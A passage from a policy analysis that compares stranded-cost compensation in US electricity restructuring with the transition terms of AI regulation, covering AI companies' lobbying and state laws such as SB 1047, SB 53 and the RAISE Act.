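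Most estimates put these stranded costs at $100 billion to $200 billion nationwide, according to Cohen (1998) in *Electric Utilities*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office. Power plants made up roughly a third, and contracts to buy power made up another third. Utilities had signed many of these contracts under a 1978 federal law meant to support small producers. Some states had set the contract prices by assuming that oil would reach $100 a barrel, but in 1998 it cost less than $15. The rest were mostly past expenses that regulators had promised to let utilities collect later.

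In May 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened the wholesale electricity market through Order 888, which let utilities recover all their stranded costs from certain wholesale customers that left. A departing customer owed the revenue the utility had expected from it, minus the market value of the power. Suppose a town paid $10 million a year for power with a market value of $6 million, and the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the town for five more years. The town would owe $20 million, before discounting.

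The utility could claim this even for years after the contract ended, if it showed it had reasonably expected a renewal. This was far more generous than takings law, which would have given Nvidia nothing for its lost Chinese orders. Cohen notes that the formula also compensated utilities for inefficiency, because it covered high running costs as well as unrecovered investments.

California's legislature passed a restructuring law, AB 1890, the same year. The California Budget & Policy Center explains that the law froze electricity rates and let the three big private utilities use the difference between those rates and their costs to pay for unprofitable assets. If the frozen price was 10 cents a unit, delivery cost 4 cents and wholesale power cost 3 cents, the utility could put the remaining 3 cents towards its stranded costs. For most stranded costs, the recovery period ran from January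 1998 to the end of 2001 at the latest.

Households and small businesses received a 10% rate cut, financed by state-authorised bonds that the same customers would repay through their bills. A special trust sold $6 billion of the bonds in late 1997, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 9* (1998). The law also promised that the state would not change the bond arrangements or the charges that supported recovery. This partly addressed the problem Davis describes, because any later legislature that broke the promise would also face angry bondholders.

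Other states reached similar bargains. Borenstein and Bushnell found that utilities in every restructuring state persuaded regulators to compensate them for their losses, and that most plans aimed for 100% recovery and the rest for nearly that. Competition then spread quickly, and independent producers' share of American electricity generation rose from 1.6% in 1997 to 25% in 2002.

### Was the payment justified?

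Sidak and Spulber (1996) made the legal case for paying in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*. They argued that each utility had agreed with the state to serve every customer at regulated prices in return for a protected market and a fair chance to recover its investment. If the state let in competitors but kept the utility's obligations in place, they argued, it broke this contract and owed the income that investors had expected, and the Fifth Amendment would require the same sum.

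In *The Takings Clause and Improvident Regulatory Bargains*, Hovenkamp replies that no such contract exists in writing, as Sidak and Spulber concede. They infer the contract from statutes, rulings and other public records. But the Supreme Court held in the 1837 *Charles River Bridge* case, on which they also rely, that courts should read a state's promises narrowly. Hovenkamp adds that most utilities chose their own investments, often with little supervision, and he shares Kaplow's concern about overinvestment.

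McArthur's *Cost Responsibility or Regulatory Indulgence for Electricity's Stranded Costs?* argues that regulators contradicted themselves. FERC and California justified competition by pointing to the utilities' inefficiency, then treated the utilities as blameless for the resulting costs. FERC had been stricter when it deregulated natural gas pipelines, making them bear many of their losses from similar mistakes.

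Gas deregulation went ahead without full payment to the pipelines, which weakens the claim that reform needed it. But FERC could impose much of the gas reform itself, while retail electricity reform needed action in each state. Cohen reported in 1998 that the dispute over stranded costs was delaying reform in many states, which suggests that utilities had real power to obstruct it. Every restructuring state paid all or nearly all of these costs, so nobody can compare them with similar states that paid nothing.

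AI companies have a weaker claim to compensation than the utilities did. No law requires them to serve everyone or caps their profits in return for a protected market. They also have no captive customers who could cover the losses through their bills, so the money would probably have to come from taxpayers.

### The fight over the price

As predicted, paying for losses shifted much of the dispute to how much to pay. The utility Niagara Mohawk estimated that stranded costs could reach $200 billion, while the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, put them at $10 billion to $20 billion, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly. Each estimate suited the organisation that made it, since many publicly owned utilities bought power from private ones.

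The timing of reform mattered as much as the method. In Texas, regulators' staff estimated anything from a loss of $22 billion to a gain of $2.9 billion (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Stranded Costs Projected at -$2.9B to $22B*). The highest loss estimates assumed competition for all customers in 1998, and the lowest assumed a phase-in lasting until 2006, so a slow enough transition might have left no loss to compensate.

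Many of the feared losses never happened. Hovenkamp cites recent sales in which every power plant sold for more than its book value, and one group in Massachusetts sold for six times book value. States that had paid based on forecasts therefore risked paying for losses that did not exist. California and Massachusetts partly avoided this by making utilities sell plants and using the sale prices to measure the loss. A government that bought out AI clusters could not use this method after a shutdown, because the ban would lower the price. It could sell a few clusters before announcing the rule, though investors might guess that a rule was coming.

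In 1998 Californian consumer groups tried to undo part of the bargain with Proposition 9, a ballot measure that would have stopped utilities from charging customers for unprofitable nuclear plants, which the Legislative Analyst's Office valued at about $10 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Utilities, Others Fight Rate-Cutting Measure* (1998) reported that by mid-October the utilities had put $29 million into defeating it. From July to September, opponents spent $22 million and supporters $129,000. The opponents paid a former state treasurer's firm $104,000 to study the measure, and he then appeared in one of their advertisements.

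The sponsor's account, Consumer Watchdog's *The 1998 Ballot Measure to Protect Ratepayers*, puts the utilities' total spending at $40 million. With $10 billion at stake, that was worth spending if it lowered the chance of the loss by just 0.4 percentage points. Voters rejected the measure by 73% to 27%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 9*. Money may not have decided the result, since the margin was so large and both main parties and several environmental groups also opposed the measure.

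Proposition 9 shows that recipients can come to defend a payment as an asset, much as they would defend an exemption. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FERC Should Not Assist Stranded Cost Recovery* warned that utilities would expect compensation again whenever later competition made their plants obsolete.

California's form of payment was also risky for the utilities. Wholesale prices rose steeply in the summer of 2000, but the two largest utilities could not raise their frozen rates. In the example above, a wholesale price of 15 cents would have turned the 3-cent surplus into a 9-cent loss on every unit. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt and Southern California Edison nearly did. Other states then largely stopped restructuring. A fixed payment would have left the utilities less exposed, though it would not have prevented the shortage or the market manipulation that raised prices.

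### What AI companies spend and what they ask for

AI companies have increased their political spending quickly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to just over $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though much of that went to subjects other than AI.

They and their investors have put far more into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets for the 2026 midterms was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to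 Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Asset theory does not easily explain Anthropic's donation, because a strict rule could destroy much of what the company owns. Colgan and colleagues allow that owners may support a rule because it hurts their rivals more. Anthropic may also believe the rules are necessary, as it has long said. Both explanations predict the donation, so the donation cannot show which is right.

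We can also learn little about transition policy from these totals. A request concerns transition terms if it would treat existing models or equipment differently from new ones. Leading the Future wants one national law to replace stricter state laws, and that change would help a model released in 2030 as much as one already on sale. The group opposes a kind of regulation, and compensation for existing assets would not resolve its objection.

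The disputes over state safety laws were mostly of the same kind. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans and a way to shut down very large models. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks. Meta objected to making developers responsible for what others did with open models. Anthropic asked the state to punish companies after serious harm instead of enforcing detailed duties beforehand. A later start date or an exemption for older models would not have resolved any of these objections.

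Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect three months later. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so an unchanged older model doesn't need one. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice or a federal agreement instead, which would have reduced duplicate work for both new and old models.

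New York's RAISE Act offers slightly better evidence. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signature. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December takes effect in January 2027, about a year after she signed it. But the same negotiations also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. It is hard to tell how much the later date mattered to companies that were also winning a weaker law.

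The clearest request for transition relief came from Europe, where the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. Lawmakers later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, but they also had a separate reason to do so, because the technical standards were late.

### How the seven cases compare

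The table lists the relief, the response and the result in each case. Germany has two rows because it treated its nuclear and coal plants differently.

| Case | Relief | What the losers did | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump stocks | 90 days, no payment | Many owners' fates are unrecorded; some sued | Supreme Court rejected it in 2024; claims for payment continue |
| California's AB 2013 | Fifteen months' notice | xAI sued; OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries | In force during xAI's appeal |
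| Nvidia's H20 | None | Nvidia lobbied and resold some stock | Washington agreed to license sales after three months |
| Data-centre moratoria | Varies; some spare approved projects | Developers sued or sought exemptions | Hill County withdrew its halt; Maine's governor vetoed a bill; others remain |
| EU AI Act | Delay and an exemption for existing systems | Companies asked for a longer pause | Lawmakers postponed the duties and widened the exemption |
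| German nuclear exit | No payment at first, €2.43 billion after ten years | Owners sued, then settled | The reactors closed |
| German coal exit | Negotiated payments and auctions | Owners bargained and bid | Closures continue, some ahead of schedule |
| US federal proposals | None | No separate fight over transition terms | No moratorium or stock transfer enacted |

The prediction about payment has the most support. German coal owners and American utilities accepted large changes and argued mainly about money, and the German nuclear companies dropped their lawsuits once they had a settlement. But all three cases involved a few regulated energy companies that governments could bargain with. The nuclear payments also followed a court order, so they were not purely a way to win consent.

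The prediction that owners without relief will fight hard is only partly right. Nvidia lobbied, and several developers went to court. But OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the California disclosure law that xAI challenged, although the state offered none of them an exemption. They probably complied partly because a general summary of training data costs little to produce. Owners who stand to lose little may comply no matter how unfair they think a rule is.

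Lawsuits can also work as lobbying. *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) points out that a takings claim can put political pressure on a government even if it fails or is only threatened. Forsyth County's rejected moratorium is an example.

Owners do defend their exemptions. American power companies argued for decades that they had not modified their old plants, and local companies in Durham asked the county to keep its exemption for smaller data centres. A stronger prediction is that exempt incumbents will campaign for strict rules on newcomers, but none of the seven cases clearly shows this. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not an example, because the law also covers Anthropic's own future models.

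The EU's postponement fits the prediction that delay leads to more delay, but it is a single case with another plausible cause. California did not extend the deadline for AB 2013. Delay may carry another danger, since it gave a new president time to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule.

A more serious weakness of all these comparisons is that a powerful industry is more likely both to win compensation and to weaken a rule, so the two can occur together even if neither causes the other. Better evidence would come from several states that adopted the same safety duty but treated existing models differently. Researchers could compare what the same companies asked for in each state and whether the laws survived.
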